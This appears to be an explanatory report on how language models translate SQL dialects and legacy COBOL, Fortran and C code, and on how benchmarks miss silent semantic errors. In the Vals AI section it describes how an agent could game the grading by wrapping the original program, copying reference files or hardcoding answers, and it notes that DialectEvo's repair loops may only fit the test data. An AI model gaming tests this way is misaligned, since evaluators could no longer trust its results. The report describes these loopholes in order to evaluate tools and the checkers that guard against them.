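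A wrong reference answer has no direct effect on PARROT's second score, which compares the translation's output with the source query's output. Other benchmarks compare the translation's output with the reference's output. If a share e of the references give wrong results on the test data, a perfect translator scores only 1 − e on these benchmarks, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the references can score higher.

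That share may be large. In the tests described earlier, An and Rigger found that 28% of PARROT's SQLite reference translations failed to run or gave different results. A perfect translator graded against those answers would score about 72%. They tested 867 pairs, more than PARROT's main set contains, so at least some came from its larger sets. The main set may be cleaner.

PARROT's filtering step may have concentrated the errors. To make the benchmark harder, the researchers removed queries that small models translated successfully. If the check was faulty, a correct translation could count as a failure, and the query would stay in the benchmark.

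### What matching results leave out

*DLBENCH* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,402 translation tasks across seven database systems. About half come from BIRD, a collection of SQLite queries on realistic databases, and the rest come from MySQL's and PostgreSQL's own test suites. GPT-4o-mini translated about 35% of the statements successfully. Experts translated the others by hand and reviewed the whole set.

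GPT-4o did best, with results that matched the reference on 70% of tasks, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 67%. Only 28% of GPT-4o's translations had the same text as the reference, mostly because a correct query can be written in many ways. GPT-4o scored between 79% and 88% on the BIRD queries, depending on the target, but between 43% and 53% on the test-suite statements for five of the six targets. These scores suggest the opposite of Lin and colleagues' conclusion that models handle short, varied statements better than long, realistic queries. Test suites exercise rare features, which may cause more errors than length does. Adding explanations of the relevant dialect features to the prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the test-suite half by 7 to 17 points.

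Lin and colleagues criticise earlier work for judging translations by their results alone. If a MySQL table numbers its rows automatically with `AUTO_INCREMENT`, a translator might turn that column into a plain integer in PostgreSQL. The existing data would load correctly and every query on it would return the right rows, but the database would no longer number new rows automatically. If a translator drops a `UNIQUE` constraint, the new database will accept duplicates without raising an error. Comparing results can also fail a correct translation. For example, MySQL displays a time as `2008-04-30 00:00:00`, while PostgreSQL may display the same time with six extra zeros for the fraction of a second.

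The experts who labelled DLBench's pairs as equivalent therefore consulted the official documentation as well as the results. But the benchmark's main score compares results on only one database, and for statements that change data, it compares only the number of affected rows. If the original UPDATE raises salaries by 2% and the translated one raises them by 20%, both change the same number of rows and the translation passes.

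Both benchmarks also exclude many of the queries most prone to silent error. The PARROT researchers dropped queries that the target's parser already accepted, and Lin and colleagues dropped statements that conform to the 1992 SQL standard. These filters remove queries that need no translation, but they also remove queries that are legal everywhere and still give different answers, such as a descending sort on a column with NULLs. Lin and colleagues ran 100 of the standard-conforming queries on seven systems and found no differences. However, the true rate of differences could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and the test could reveal only differences that its data exposed.

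### Translating less of the query

Often only one expression in a long query needs to change, but a model that rewrites the whole query can introduce errors anywhere in it. CrackSQL and RISE both limit what the model rewrites.

CrackSQL parses the source query with the target system's grammar and marks each operation that the grammar rejects. For each one, it searches the target's documentation for a function or keyword that does the same job, using a model trained to recognise equivalent functions from their syntax and descriptions. A language model then translates only the marked operation, with descriptions of the operation and its match in the prompt. If the result fails, CrackSQL widens the span to include neighbouring operations and tries again.

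For example, a PostgreSQL query may compute a person's age in years like this:

```sql
EXTRACT(YEAR FROM AGE(CURRENT_DATE, birthday))     -- PostgreSQL
TIMESTAMPDIFF(YEAR, birthday, CURRENT_DATE)        -- MySQL
```

MySQL has no `AGE` function, so CrackSQL marks the `AGE` call first. No single MySQL function replaces it, but once the marked span also includes `EXTRACT`, the two calls together match `TIMESTAMPDIFF`.

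Zhou and colleagues compared CrackSQL, which uses GPT-4o, with GPT-4o on its own. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of queries:

| Direction | Queries | GPT-4o: run | GPT-4o: match | CrackSQL: run | CrackSQL: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL to MySQL | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 23 |
| MySQL to PostgreSQL | 63 | 32 | 28 | 54 | 50 |
| PostgreSQL to Oracle Database | 43 | 26 | 24 | 30 | 29 |
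| Oracle Database to PostgreSQL | 13 | 11 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| MySQL to Oracle Database | 82 | 10 | 9 | 49 | 35 |
| Oracle Database to MySQL | 15 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 247 | 110 | 98 | 186 | 157 |

CrackSQL raises the number of translations with matching results from 98 to 157. The number that run but return different results also rises, from 12 to 29. Zhou and colleagues attribute most such mismatches to decimal precision and the order of unsorted rows, so the number of real silent errors is probably lower.

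Showing GPT-4o the database's error messages raised the number of matches from 28 to 43 when it translated from MySQL to PostgreSQL. From PostgreSQL to MySQL, one more query ran but three fewer matched. The drop may be due to chance, since this second test had only 31 queries. It could also be because an error message identifies what the database rejected but doesn't show what the query should return.

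In its first step, CrackSQL never marks an operation that the target grammar accepts, even if the operation means something else there, as with the double bar, `||`. CrackSQL doesn't run the queries, because companies often don't allow that. Its only remaining safeguard is a language model's judgement of whether the two queries are equivalent.

RISE executes the source query on the target system and records the error message or the mismatch in results. It then deletes random parts of the query, keeping a deletion only if the shorter query still runs on the source system and still fails in the same way on the target. After a language model trims the query further, a model translates it. RISE compares the structure of the short query and its translation, finds the smallest part that differs, and replaces specific names and numbers with placeholders to form a rule. For example, if `FETCH FIRST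 100 ROWS ONLY` became `LIMIT 100`, the rule covers any number of rows. RISE then applies the rule to the original query, so the model never rewrites the rest of the text.

The researchers first tested models without this method, on 99 complex business queries from the standard TPC-DS benchmark and 44 stored procedures, which are small programs kept inside a database. On its own, GPT-4o produced 13 translations that failed with errors and 21 that were not equivalent to the source, so silent errors outnumbered the errors that caused failures, unlike in the ByteHouse test. The model sometimes changed code that needed no translation, for example by shortening `GROUP BY a, b, c` to `GROUP BY a, b` or replacing a sum of sums with a single sum.

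RISE translated 97 of the 99 queries and all 44 procedures correctly. GPT-4o, given error feedback and a summary of dialect features, translated 90 queries and 34 procedures correctly. RISE's two failures were silent. It had missed a dialect difference, such as the changed meaning of the `||` operator, but both systems returned empty results on the test data, so the automatic comparison passed. A person found the errors by reading the queries.

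The same researchers ran CrackSQL on the TPC-DS queries, and in 14 of its 19 failures the translation differed in meaning from the original. In one, the model wrongly treated MySQL as lacking `INTERSECT`, which returns only rows found in both results, and used `UNION`, which returns rows found in either. RISE has trouble with division, because whether a PostgreSQL `/` keeps the fraction depends on column types, which RISE's rules don't take into account.

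### Turning failures into rules

RISE derives a rule from one query at a time, while *DialectEvo* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns in failures across many queries. The system first tries SQLGlot, an open-source rule-based translator. If the translated query fails to run or its output doesn't match the source query's, GPT-5-mini translates the query and makes up to three rounds of repairs, using the error message or the mismatched rows. The system logs queries that still fail and groups them by type of error. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads each group together with the documentation and writes a general rule. For example, one rule says that Oracle Database needs a CASE expression wherever a MySQL query would have a true-or-false expression in its list of selected columns. The system includes these rules in later prompts to GPT-5-mini.

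From PostgreSQL to Oracle Database, accuracy rose in steps:

| Stage | Results match |
|---|---|
| SQLGlot alone | 79.0% |
| With GPT-5-mini as a fallback | 86.1% |
| With repair rounds | 98.2% |
| After one round of rule-writing | 99.3% |
| After three rounds | 99.6% |

Across all twelve directions among four database systems, DialectEvo scores between 98.7% and 99.8%. GPT-5-mini alone scores between 79% and 98%.

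The test's design makes these scores higher than a migration team should expect. The queries come from BIRD, and Zhou and colleagues found that over 89% of BIRD's queries are not specific to any one system. Gao and colleagues also kept only the queries they could validate across dialects, between 1,392 and 1,501 of the 1,534 in BIRD's development set. The excluded queries probably include those on which the systems disagree. If every excluded query counted as a failure, the score for translating from Hive (a system for very large datasets) to Oracle Database would fall from 99.6% to about 90%.

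Another problem is that the repair rounds use the same comparison that later determines the score. A model that edits a query until the mismatch disappears will score well, whether its edits resolve the underlying difference or only fit the data. Gao and colleagues describe no held-out inputs that could distinguish these cases. They do test the finished rules without further updates, and accuracy drops by less than one point, but they don't describe a separate set of queries for that test.

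DialectEvo compares results more strictly than many benchmarks, which treat results as sets and so ignore repeated rows. A comparison of sets would miss the error if a translator replaced `UNION`, which removes duplicates, with `UNION ALL`, which keeps them. DialectEvo counts duplicates, and it checks the order of rows if the query specifies one. Gao and colleagues still warn that different queries may return the same results on the current data, and that their score does not guarantee equivalence.

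Researchers now use a similar check when creating answer keys for benchmarks. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark for turning English questions into SQL, used GPT-5-mini to translate SQLite queries into other dialects. The researchers automatically accepted a translation if its results matched the original query's under a stricter test than comparing them as sets. Any translation with a silent error that passes this check becomes a reference answer.

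### Adding a model to a rule engine

Microsoft's Horizon keeps a conventional rule engine and uses a language model only for what the engine can't do. Emani and colleagues describe the process for a move from Oracle Database to SQL Server:

1. The rule engine translates what it can. It leaves the rest unchanged and adds comments that mark warnings and errors.
2. The model receives the original script and the partial translation. Its instructions are to identify the parts it may edit and then complete them.
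3. The target system's parser and compiler check the result. The parser catches illegal syntax, and the compiler catches problems such as references to missing tables.
4. The spurious-edit check rejects the script if the model has changed anything that the engine translated without a warning.
5. Where possible, Horizon runs the source and the translation on the same data and compares the results.
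6. A person reviews the script before it goes into the new database.

When a check fails, Horizon sends the errors back to the model and repeats the check, up to a limit, before going on to the next one.

The spurious-edit check prevents the kind of damage that *RISE* found in long queries, but Emani and colleagues note that it also blocks useful improvements to the engine's output. It would also stop the model from correcting any part that the engine had translated wrongly without a warning.

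Step 5 needs data, and customers are often unwilling to share theirs. Horizon therefore generates its own:

```text
put 2 random rows in every table
for each script:
    run the script
    while the result is empty or NULL, and attempts remain:
        show the model the script, its tables' definitions
            and their current rows
        ask for extra rows that would produce a result
        insert them and run the script again
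```

This reduces the problem of one empty result matching another, which hid RISE's two failures. But the procedure stops as soon as a script returns anything. If the source selects amounts above 100 and the translation selects amounts of 100 or more, a single row with an amount of 250 is enough to stop the procedure, and the scripts agree because both return that row. The method covers queries, views (stored queries) and functions, but not stored procedures or triggers, which may change the database instead of returning a result.

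Emani and colleagues tested Horizon with GPT-4o on 113 scripts from a production application's test suite, grouped by how the rule engine had coped. The table gives the share of translations equivalent to the source:

| Rule engine's outcome | Scripts | Engine alone | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o and parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 30 | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| Warnings and errors | 9 | 11% | 11% | 33% |
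| Errors | 74 | 5% | 74% | 76% |

Overall, the number of equivalent scripts rises from about 15 to 73. Nearly all of the gain comes from scripts where the engine had reported errors. Scripts with only warnings improve much less, and more than half are still not equivalent. A warning typically means that the two dialects are not fully compatible, so running both versions on data should help most with these scripts. The published results don't include that check, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers judged equivalence.

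### Comparing the scores

The four systems differ in how they accept a translation, and their developers differ in how they score the result:

| System | Accepts a translation if | Researchers count it as correct if |
|---|---|---|
| CrackSQL | The target grammar accepts it and a model judges it equivalent | Its results are identical, including precision and row order |
| RISE | It runs with the same results or the same changes to the database | The same, and a person confirms that the meaning is the same |
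| DialectEvo | Its results match, including duplicates and any specified order | The same |
| Horizon | It passes the parser, compiler and spurious-edit checks, and matches on generated rows where possible | It is "semantically equivalent", by an unstated method |

Only RISE has a scoring rule that extends its acceptance check, and the extension exposed the two silent errors.

SQLGlot's score depends heavily on which of these studies tests it. From PostgreSQL to MySQL, it scores 97% in DialectEvo's test, 76% in RISE's and 71% in CrackSQL's. On the BIRD half of DLBench, which leaves out standard-conforming queries, it scores 8% across the targets it supports. Because the tests differ so much, DialectEvo's 99% and CrackSQL's 74% from PostgreSQL to MySQL are weak evidence of which system is better. CrackSQL scored 99% when Gao and colleagues ran it on their own queries.

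The newest models in these studies are GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Pro, and stronger ones were available by late 2026. The stronger models probably make fewer mistakes, especially on rare functions and long queries. But DialectEvo's benchmark could hardly measure the improvement, because the older models already score about 99% on it with feedback and rules. A test of stronger models would need queries that mean different things in different dialects, and data on which that difference changes the results.

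## What changes when code moves to another language?

General-purpose languages differ in many of the same ways as SQL dialects, such as how they divide, round and sort, and how they represent missing values. They also differ in details that SQL mostly hides, such as how many bits a number occupies and where a record's fields sit in memory. The target language can nearly always reproduce the original behaviour, but it often has another construct that looks more like the source code and behaves differently on some inputs.

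### Integers

C programs often pack four small numbers into one large one. In an example that Hassnain found in the output of a translator called Flourine, the C function takes four 8-bit numbers. With shorter variable names, the original and the Rust translation are:

```c
return a | (b << 8) | (c << 16) | (d << 24);
```

```rust
let a = a as u32;
let b = b.wrapping_shl(8) as u32;
let c = c.wrapping_shl(16) as u32;
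let d = d.wrapping_shl(24) as u32;
a.wrapping_add(b).wrapping_add(c).wrapping_add(d)
```

Shifting a number left by 8 bits multiplies it by 256, provided the result fits. C widens each 8-bit number to 32 bits before shifting, so it does fit. Rust never widens a number unless the code requests it, and here the request, `as u32`, comes after the shift. The method `wrapping_shl` divides the shift distance by the number's width and uses only the remainder. Since 8, 16 and 24 all leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 8, none of the numbers moves:

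| Input | Contribution in C | Contribution in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| a = 24 | 24 | 24 |
| b = 211 | 211 × 256 = 54,016 | 211 |
| c = 56 | 56 × 65,536 = 3,670,016 | 56 |
| d = 46 | 46 × 16,777,216 = 771,751,936 | 46 |
| Total | 775,475,992 | 337 |

Writing `(b as u32) << 8` would have been correct. Rust's compiler rejects a plain `b << 8` on an 8-bit number, so using `wrapping_shl` replaced a compile error with a silent one. The error is easy to catch, though, because the two functions agree only if b, c and d are all zero. When d is 128 or more, the C code has undefined behaviour because the shift moves a bit into the sign bit.

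Overflow is harder to catch. In six functions from another translator, Vert, the C version returns a 64-bit integer and the Rust version returns a 32-bit one. If such a function computed factorials, both versions would return 479,001,600 for 12. The factorial of 13 is 6,227,020,800, which doesn't fit in 32 bits, so the Rust version would return 1,932,053,504 if the result wrapped around. By default, a Rust debug build crashes on overflow and a release build wraps the result. Two of the crashes disappeared when Hassnain compiled the same Rust with the other setting.

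Integer division differs between languages for negative numbers. C, Java and Rust drop the fraction, while Python's `//` rounds down. *Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a translation that turned Python's `i // 10` into Java's `i / 10`. Both give 5 when i is 57, but when i is −57, Python gives −6 and Java gives −5. The paper suggests following the division with `Math.floor`, but this doesn't help with integers, because Java has already dropped the fraction. The matching function is `Math.floorDiv`. Remainders change too. In Python, −57 % 10 is 3, but in Java it is −7, so a translated program that uses the remainder as a position in a list would crash.

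### Decimals

A COBOL program declares how many digits each number has. A field declared as `PIC 9(5)V99` has five digits before the decimal point and two after it. If a calculation produces more decimal places than the field can hold, COBOL drops the extra digits unless the statement includes the word `ROUNDED`, according to IBM's *Enterprise COBOL for z/OS 6.3 Language Reference* (2024). Suppose a bank calculates interest of 3.75% with this statement, and a translator writes the Java below it:

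```cobol
COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * 0.0375
```

```java
interest = balance.multiply(new BigDecimal("0.0375"))
                  .setScale(2, RoundingMode.HALF_UP);
```

On a balance of 1,234.56, the exact interest is 46.296. COBOL stores 46.29 and Java stores 46.30. Over a million such postings, the totals differ by 10,000 currency units. If the balances varied, the third decimal would be 5 or more only about half the time, so the difference would be nearer 5,000.

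In Java, the programmer has to choose a rounding rule, because `setScale(2)` on its own throws an exception if it would lose digits. `HALF_UP` is the rule people learn at school, and it is the right translation when the COBOL includes `ROUNDED`. The only clue that this code needs `RoundingMode.DOWN` instead is that the COBOL omits `ROUNDED`.

IBM's COBOL always rounds the result of a floating-point calculation, with or without `ROUNDED`, so the translator also has to look up the types of the fields. The precision of intermediate results depends on a compiler option, according to IBM's *Intermediate results and arithmetic precision*, and someone who has only the source text can't tell which option the bank used.

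COBOL can also drop a number's leading digits, as when the two-digit field described earlier receives 105 and keeps 05. According to IBM's manual, if the statement has an `ON SIZE ERROR` phrase, the field keeps its old value and the program runs the instruction that follows the phrase. Java's `BigDecimal` prevents floating-point errors, but it doesn't reproduce COBOL's arithmetic because it doesn't limit numbers to a fixed field size. The equivalence check in Blain's Ironproof doesn't model overflow, rounding or the loss of digits when a value is stored.

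### Sorting and order

IBM mainframes traditionally store text in a character code called EBCDIC, while most other computers use ASCII or its extension, Unicode. According to IBM's *Application programming on z/OS*, EBCDIC puts lower-case letters first, then capitals, then digits, and ASCII puts these three groups in the reverse order. In an example from IBM's *Differences Between EBCDIC and ASCII Collating Sequence Sort Orders*, 7AB comes after V1G and Y2W in EBCDIC but before both in ASCII.

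COBOL programs on these mainframes sort in EBCDIC order unless the program specifies another (IBM's *Choosing alternate collating sequences*). The order also governs comparisons, merges and indexed files, according to IBM's *EBCDIC and ASCII collating sequences*, so a program can depend on it without sorting anything. Suppose a program matches payments to customers by reading two files sorted by customer code. The customers are V1G and 7AB, in that order, and there is one payment, for 7AB. The program compares the current customer's code with the payment's code and follows three rules:

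1. If the customer's code is lower, read the next customer.
2. If the codes are equal, post the payment.
3. If the customer's code is higher, reject the payment, because its customer is missing.

In COBOL, V1G is lower than 7AB, so the program moves on to customer 7AB and posts the payment. In Java, an ordinary string comparison puts V1G higher than 7AB, and the program rejects a valid payment. Re-sorting both files in ASCII order would fix this program but could break others that read the same files.

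Codes made up only of capitals or only of digits sort the same way in ASCII and EBCDIC. Tests for equality are also unaffected, as IBM's *Differences between Unicode and EBCDIC sorting sequences* notes. Running the original program may not expose the problem. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026) describes a check that runs the COBOL with GnuCOBOL, an open-source compiler, instead of the mainframe's own, and warns that mismatches between ASCII and EBCDIC may go unnoticed. If the GnuCOBOL and Java versions both use ASCII order, their results can match even when both differ from the mainframe's.

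The order of items in a collection can also change. Python's dictionaries, which store values under names, return entries in the order the program added them. Java's nearest equivalent, `HashMap`, guarantees no order. Suppose a Python program counts votes in a dictionary and announces the first candidate it finds with the highest count. If candidates a and b have two votes each and b's first vote came earlier, the program announces b. A Java translation that uses `HashMap` announces a, because `HashMap` happens to list single letters alphabetically. The results would have matched if a's first vote had come earlier. Java's `LinkedHashMap` keeps the original order. Rust's `HashMap` varies its order from run to run, so a Rust translation could pass a test once and fail it the next time.

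### Reading input

About half the defects that Hassnain found in one translator's Rust, that of ACTOR, come from reading numbers. C's functions skip spaces at the start and stop at the first character that can't belong to the number. Rust's `parse` accepts the text only if all of it is a number:

| Text to read as an integer | C (`strtol`) | Rust (`parse`) |
|---|---|---|
| `"12"` | 12 | 12 |
| `" 12"` | 12 | error |
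| `"3.14"` | 3 | error |

The consequence depends on how the Rust code handles the error. With `unwrap()` the program crashes, and with `unwrap_or(0)` it silently continues with 0. Calling `trim()` first removes the space, which fixes the second row but not the third. Rejecting 3.14 as an integer may be better than reading it as 3, but leading spaces are normal in files that align numbers in columns.

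Translation can also erase the difference between a missing value and an empty one. The C library libcsv, which reads comma-separated values, has a setting that makes it pass NULL for the empty field in `a,,b` and an empty string for the quoted field in `a,"",b`. GPT-4o's Rust version used a type that can't be NULL, so the two lines became indistinguishable. Rust's `Option` type would have preserved the difference.

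*SEDCoT* (2026), a study of COBOL-to-C translation, describes a COBOL record with two one-digit numbers and a separator between them. COBOL reads the numbers by position, but the model's C version reads numbers separated by spaces. Both versions read `3 4` as 3 and 4. If the input is `3,4`, COBOL still reads 3 and 4, but the C code stops at the comma and never sets the second number.

### Memory layout

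In COBOL, two names can refer to the same piece of memory. The `REDEFINES` clause lets a program describe one storage area in several ways (Micro Focus' *The REDEFINES Clause*). A payment date might look like this:

```cobol
05 PAY-DATE   PIC 9(8).
05 PAY-PARTS  REDEFINES PAY-DATE.
   10 PAY-YEAR   PIC 9(4).
   10 PAY-MONTH  PIC 99.
   10 PAY-DAY    PIC 99.
```

If `PAY-DATE` is 20261205, then `PAY-YEAR` is 2026. Setting `PAY-YEAR` to 2027 changes `PAY-DATE` to 20271205, because the two names share the same digits. A natural Java translation would have a separate variable for each name, so the same assignment would change the year to 2027 but leave the full date at 20261205. A test in which the program only reads the parts would not reveal this difference.

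Programs that call each other can also share storage. By default, a COBOL program passes data by reference, so the called program can change the caller's variables. If a billing program passes `AMOUNT` to another program that adds tax, `AMOUNT` in the billing program then includes the tax. In Java, a method that assigns a new `BigDecimal` to its parameter leaves the caller's variable unchanged. The translated program will therefore leave the tax off the bill unless the method returns the new value and the caller stores it.

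When programs exchange data, a field's position may be all that identifies it. In *How Devin Is Modernizing COBOL at Fortune 500 Companies* (2026), Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, gives the example of a tax number that one program calls `CUST-TAX-NUM` and another calls `WS-FIELD-01`. A translation that trimmed the spaces at the end of a name field would shift every later field, and the next program might read part of an address as the tax number.

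COBOL also has something like undefined behaviour. When a statement copies data between two overlapping fields, IBM's manual calls the result unpredictable, but an old program may still depend on what its compiler happened to do.

Languages also number positions differently. COBOL and Fortran normally count from 1, while C, C++, Java and Rust count from 0. In COBOL, the two characters starting at position 3 of "ABCDEF" are "CD". One model in the *SEDCoT* study didn't subtract 1 from the starting position when translating to C, which would give "DE" instead. It also mistranslated a loop that counts down from 1 until it reaches 1. COBOL tests the condition first, so it never enters the loop, but the C version ran it once.

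Tables of numbers add another difficulty, because Fortran stores them column by column and C++ row by row. If memory holds the numbers 1 to 6 in order, a table with two rows and three columns looks like this in each language:

| | Fortran | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Row 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |

This matters when the two languages share a file or a block of memory, or when code treats the table as one long list. *Structuring agentic AI for HPC code modernization* (2026) reports that a language model working without a fixed framework routinely struggled to convert between the two numbering systems. Some test data would hide a swap of rows and columns, such as a table of distances between cities, where the entry in row 2, column 5 equals the one in row 5, column 2.

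### Floating-point sums

Computers round a floating-point result after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. With the usual 64-bit numbers, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again, because the next number that the computer can represent is 10¹⁶ + 2. This gives two answers to the same sum:

- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0
- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

The difference is usually much smaller. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6.

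People often move Fortran to C++ so it can run on many processors at once. Each processor adds up part of the data, which changes the order of the additions. *ORB5X* (2026), which describes the translation of a plasma simulation into C++, warns that this can alter totals and other physical quantities. A correct translation may therefore not match the original's results exactly, which is another reason for testers to allow a tolerance.

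Some teams require matching digits anyway. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes moving part of the chemistry program GAMESS from an old version of Fortran to a newer one. The team required exact numerical reproduction. They argued that a plausible wrong answer might pass ordinary tests but could not reproduce an energy to twelve digits. This is a demanding test of the code that runs for the chosen molecules, but it doesn't check code that doesn't run for them.

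*ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) translates Fortran into Python and aims for results that agree in every bit. This requires copying details of the Fortran compiler's behavior. The compiler turns `x**2` into `x*x`, but Python's `**` may call a library function that rounds differently, so ForTress writes `x*x` in the Python code.

### A classification from 2023

Pan and colleagues tested seven models on translation among C, C++, Go, Java and Python. Eight people then spent about 630 hours classifying 1,748 bugs in the failed translations of the best model, GPT-4, which is now long out of date. They sorted the bugs into 15 categories in five groups:

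| Group | Share of bugs | Largest category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Data types, input and output | 33.5% | Reading input incorrectly (18.1%) |
| Differences between the languages | 30.5% | Breaking the target language's rules (24.3%) |
| Missing dependencies and wrong logic | 24.2% | Missing imports (8.6%) |
| Limits of the model | 6.6% | – |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

Violations of the target language's rules, missing imports and syntax copied from the source language made up 35% of the bugs. These usually cause error messages, which newer systems send back to the model for repair. Bugs in reading input made up a large share partly because most of the test programs came from collections where programs read their data from standard input.

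Wrong operators, such as the `/` in the division example, account for only 0.6%. But the count includes only translations that failed, so it leaves out errors that no test exposed. Silent operator errors could therefore be more common than this share suggests.

In one example, the model translated Python's `float` as Java's `Float` when it should have used `double`. Despite the similar names, Python's type has 64 bits and Java's has 32. The error shows up only with an unusual test value such as 16,777,217, which Java's `Float` rounds down to 16,777,216.

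### Why the wrong version looks right

The Fortran function `ANINT` rounds to the nearest whole number. Python's numerical library NumPy has a function called `round`, and translating one into the other seems obvious. They differ only at exact halves, which `ANINT` rounds away from zero and NumPy rounds to the nearest even number. Another common way to round, adding a half and then rounding down, fails on different inputs:

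| x | `ANINT(x)` | `np.round(x)` | `math.floor(x + 0.5)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| −2.5 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.49999999999999994 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the number is so close to a half that adding 0.5 gives exactly 1 after rounding.

Dai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 5.5 translate 50 code snippets containing `ANINT` or a related function, six times each. On average, Opus 4.6 got 46.5 wrong and Opus 5.5 got 34.5 wrong. Opus 5.5 sometimes used the version with `floor`. The snippets all target one known difficulty, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary code. They do show that a much stronger model can keep making the same kind of mistake.

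The likely explanation is that models have seen `np.round`, `HALF_UP` and `HashMap` in many programs, usually where they were the right choice, and have seen the faithful alternatives less often. The common version also gives the right result on most inputs, so everyday tests rarely reveal the error. With COBOL, models may be even more likely to carry over patterns from other languages, because most COBOL sits on private mainframes and, according to Cognition, models have trained on almost none of it.

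Values that are rare in one program can be common in another. Atoms in a crystal often lie exactly halfway across its repeating unit, so a program that simulates crystals may have to round halves all the time. Dai and colleagues found that the wrong rounding in Quantum ESPRESSO, a widely used program of this kind, changed three components of a result from −4 to 4.

The readability of translated code is little evidence that it is correct. In the *SEDCoT* study, readability scores showed no apparent trend as the share of passed tests rose. Cleaning up code during translation can also introduce errors. In *Kaizen*, Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026) added two unused variables to a simulation of nerve cells and asked a model to translate it for a different parallel programming system. The model correctly removed both variables but also removed the next line, which counts down the time before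 a cell can fire again. The translation still gave the same output as the original on three test inputs from the program's developers.

Some developers therefore forbid the language model to improve code as it translates. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that its most important instruction was to translate the Fortran line by line and never simplify it. Earlier shortcuts had produced plausible output and taken a long time to debug. The team later added a rule that any statement about a constant must quote the line of code that sets it, because the language model had once taken a wrong value from a comment. These rules guard against dropped lines and invented values, but they don't help with `ANINT`, since `np.round(x)` is already a literal translation of `ANINT(x)`.

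## How well do AI systems migrate whole programs?

To migrate a whole program, an AI system has to find everything the program does as well as translate its code. The usual tool is a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands until it marks the task as finished. By late 2026, the best agents reproduced most of the behaviour that testers checked, but seldom all of it.

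### Vals AI's benchmark

In *Code Migration* (2026), Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gives an agent a working program and asks it to rewrite the program in another language. The agent migrates 30 open-source repositories, each written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, into the other four languages, which makes 120 tasks. In ten more tasks, the agent migrates a COBOL system to Java. Some of the COBOL systems are open-source, and Vals AI built the others to exercise file formats, batch jobs and stored data.

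The agent works offline with the source program and submits its finished version. The grader then runs about 100 to 400 tests on each of the 120 migrations. The tests operate the program through typed commands, as a user would, so they work for any language. The test inputs are held out, so the agent, unlike the repair loop in DialectEvo, can't keep editing its code until the tests pass.

An agent that has the original program could pass every test without migrating anything by submitting a few lines of Java that run the original and pass on its output. A separate checker therefore inspects each submission before scoring. It gives zero to any that wrap the original, copy reference files or contain hardcoded answers, and it confirms that the code is in the requested language.

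The score is the average share of hidden tests that a model's programs pass. Vals AI archived version 1.0 on 29 October 2026 and replaced it with version 1.1, whose top three scores appear in Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.2% | below 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | 80.6% |
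| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 81.0% |

Version 1.1 has revised tests and a different agent harness, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Three models gained 13 to 17 points from these changes, so a good part of the 30% shortfall in version 1.0 had little to do with the models' ability to translate.

The COBOL results support the same conclusion. The overall score gives equal weight to each of 40 repositories, 30 command-line programs and ten COBOL systems, so COBOL makes up a quarter of it. In version 1.0, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.12% overall and 63.5% on the command-line programs, so its COBOL score must have been 4 × 65.12 − 3 × 63.5, or 70%. The same calculation gives 70%, to the nearest point, for 14 of the top 20 models, and less for the other six. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored only 36% on the command-line programs, reached 70% on COBOL.

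Models of such different strength are unlikely to have all stopped at 70% by chance. Most of them probably passed everything on the same seven systems and nothing on the other three. A fault in the tests or grading for those three seems more likely than extreme difficulty. Fixing such a fault would raise an overall score by at most 7.5 points, less than half of Sonnet 5.5's gain.

An average pass rate also says little about how many programs are ready to use. For version 1.0, Vals AI counted how many of the 120 command-line migrations reached various thresholds:

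| Model | At least half the tests | At least 65% | Every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89 | 78 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73 | 64 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 51 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 48 | 0 |

Fable 5 was the only model to reproduce all the tested behaviour of any program, although its average score was lower than Astra's. That result seems to predate the scores of Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which may also have completed some programs. Each program has several hundred tests, so passing all of them is hard even for a good translation. If each of 200 tests had an independent 99% chance of passing, all of them would pass only 13% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, though, because one missing feature can make many tests fail.

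These scores don't separate silent errors from other failures. A test counts as failed whether the new program crashes, rejects an option it should support, or prints a wrong number. Across all 79 models, the target language made almost no difference to average pass rates, which ranged from 21.9% for Rust to 23.1% for Java. But Rust's stricter compiler could still change how many of the failures are silent.

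### Why OpenAI's score is so much higher

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced an evaluation of COBOL migration, along with MultiLangBench, in which models build a database engine from scratch. According to OpenAI, the migration test measures whether a model can move an existing program to another language while preserving its behaviour. OpenAI reported a score of 97.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol but still advised expert review. The same model scored 70% on Vals AI's COBOL systems.

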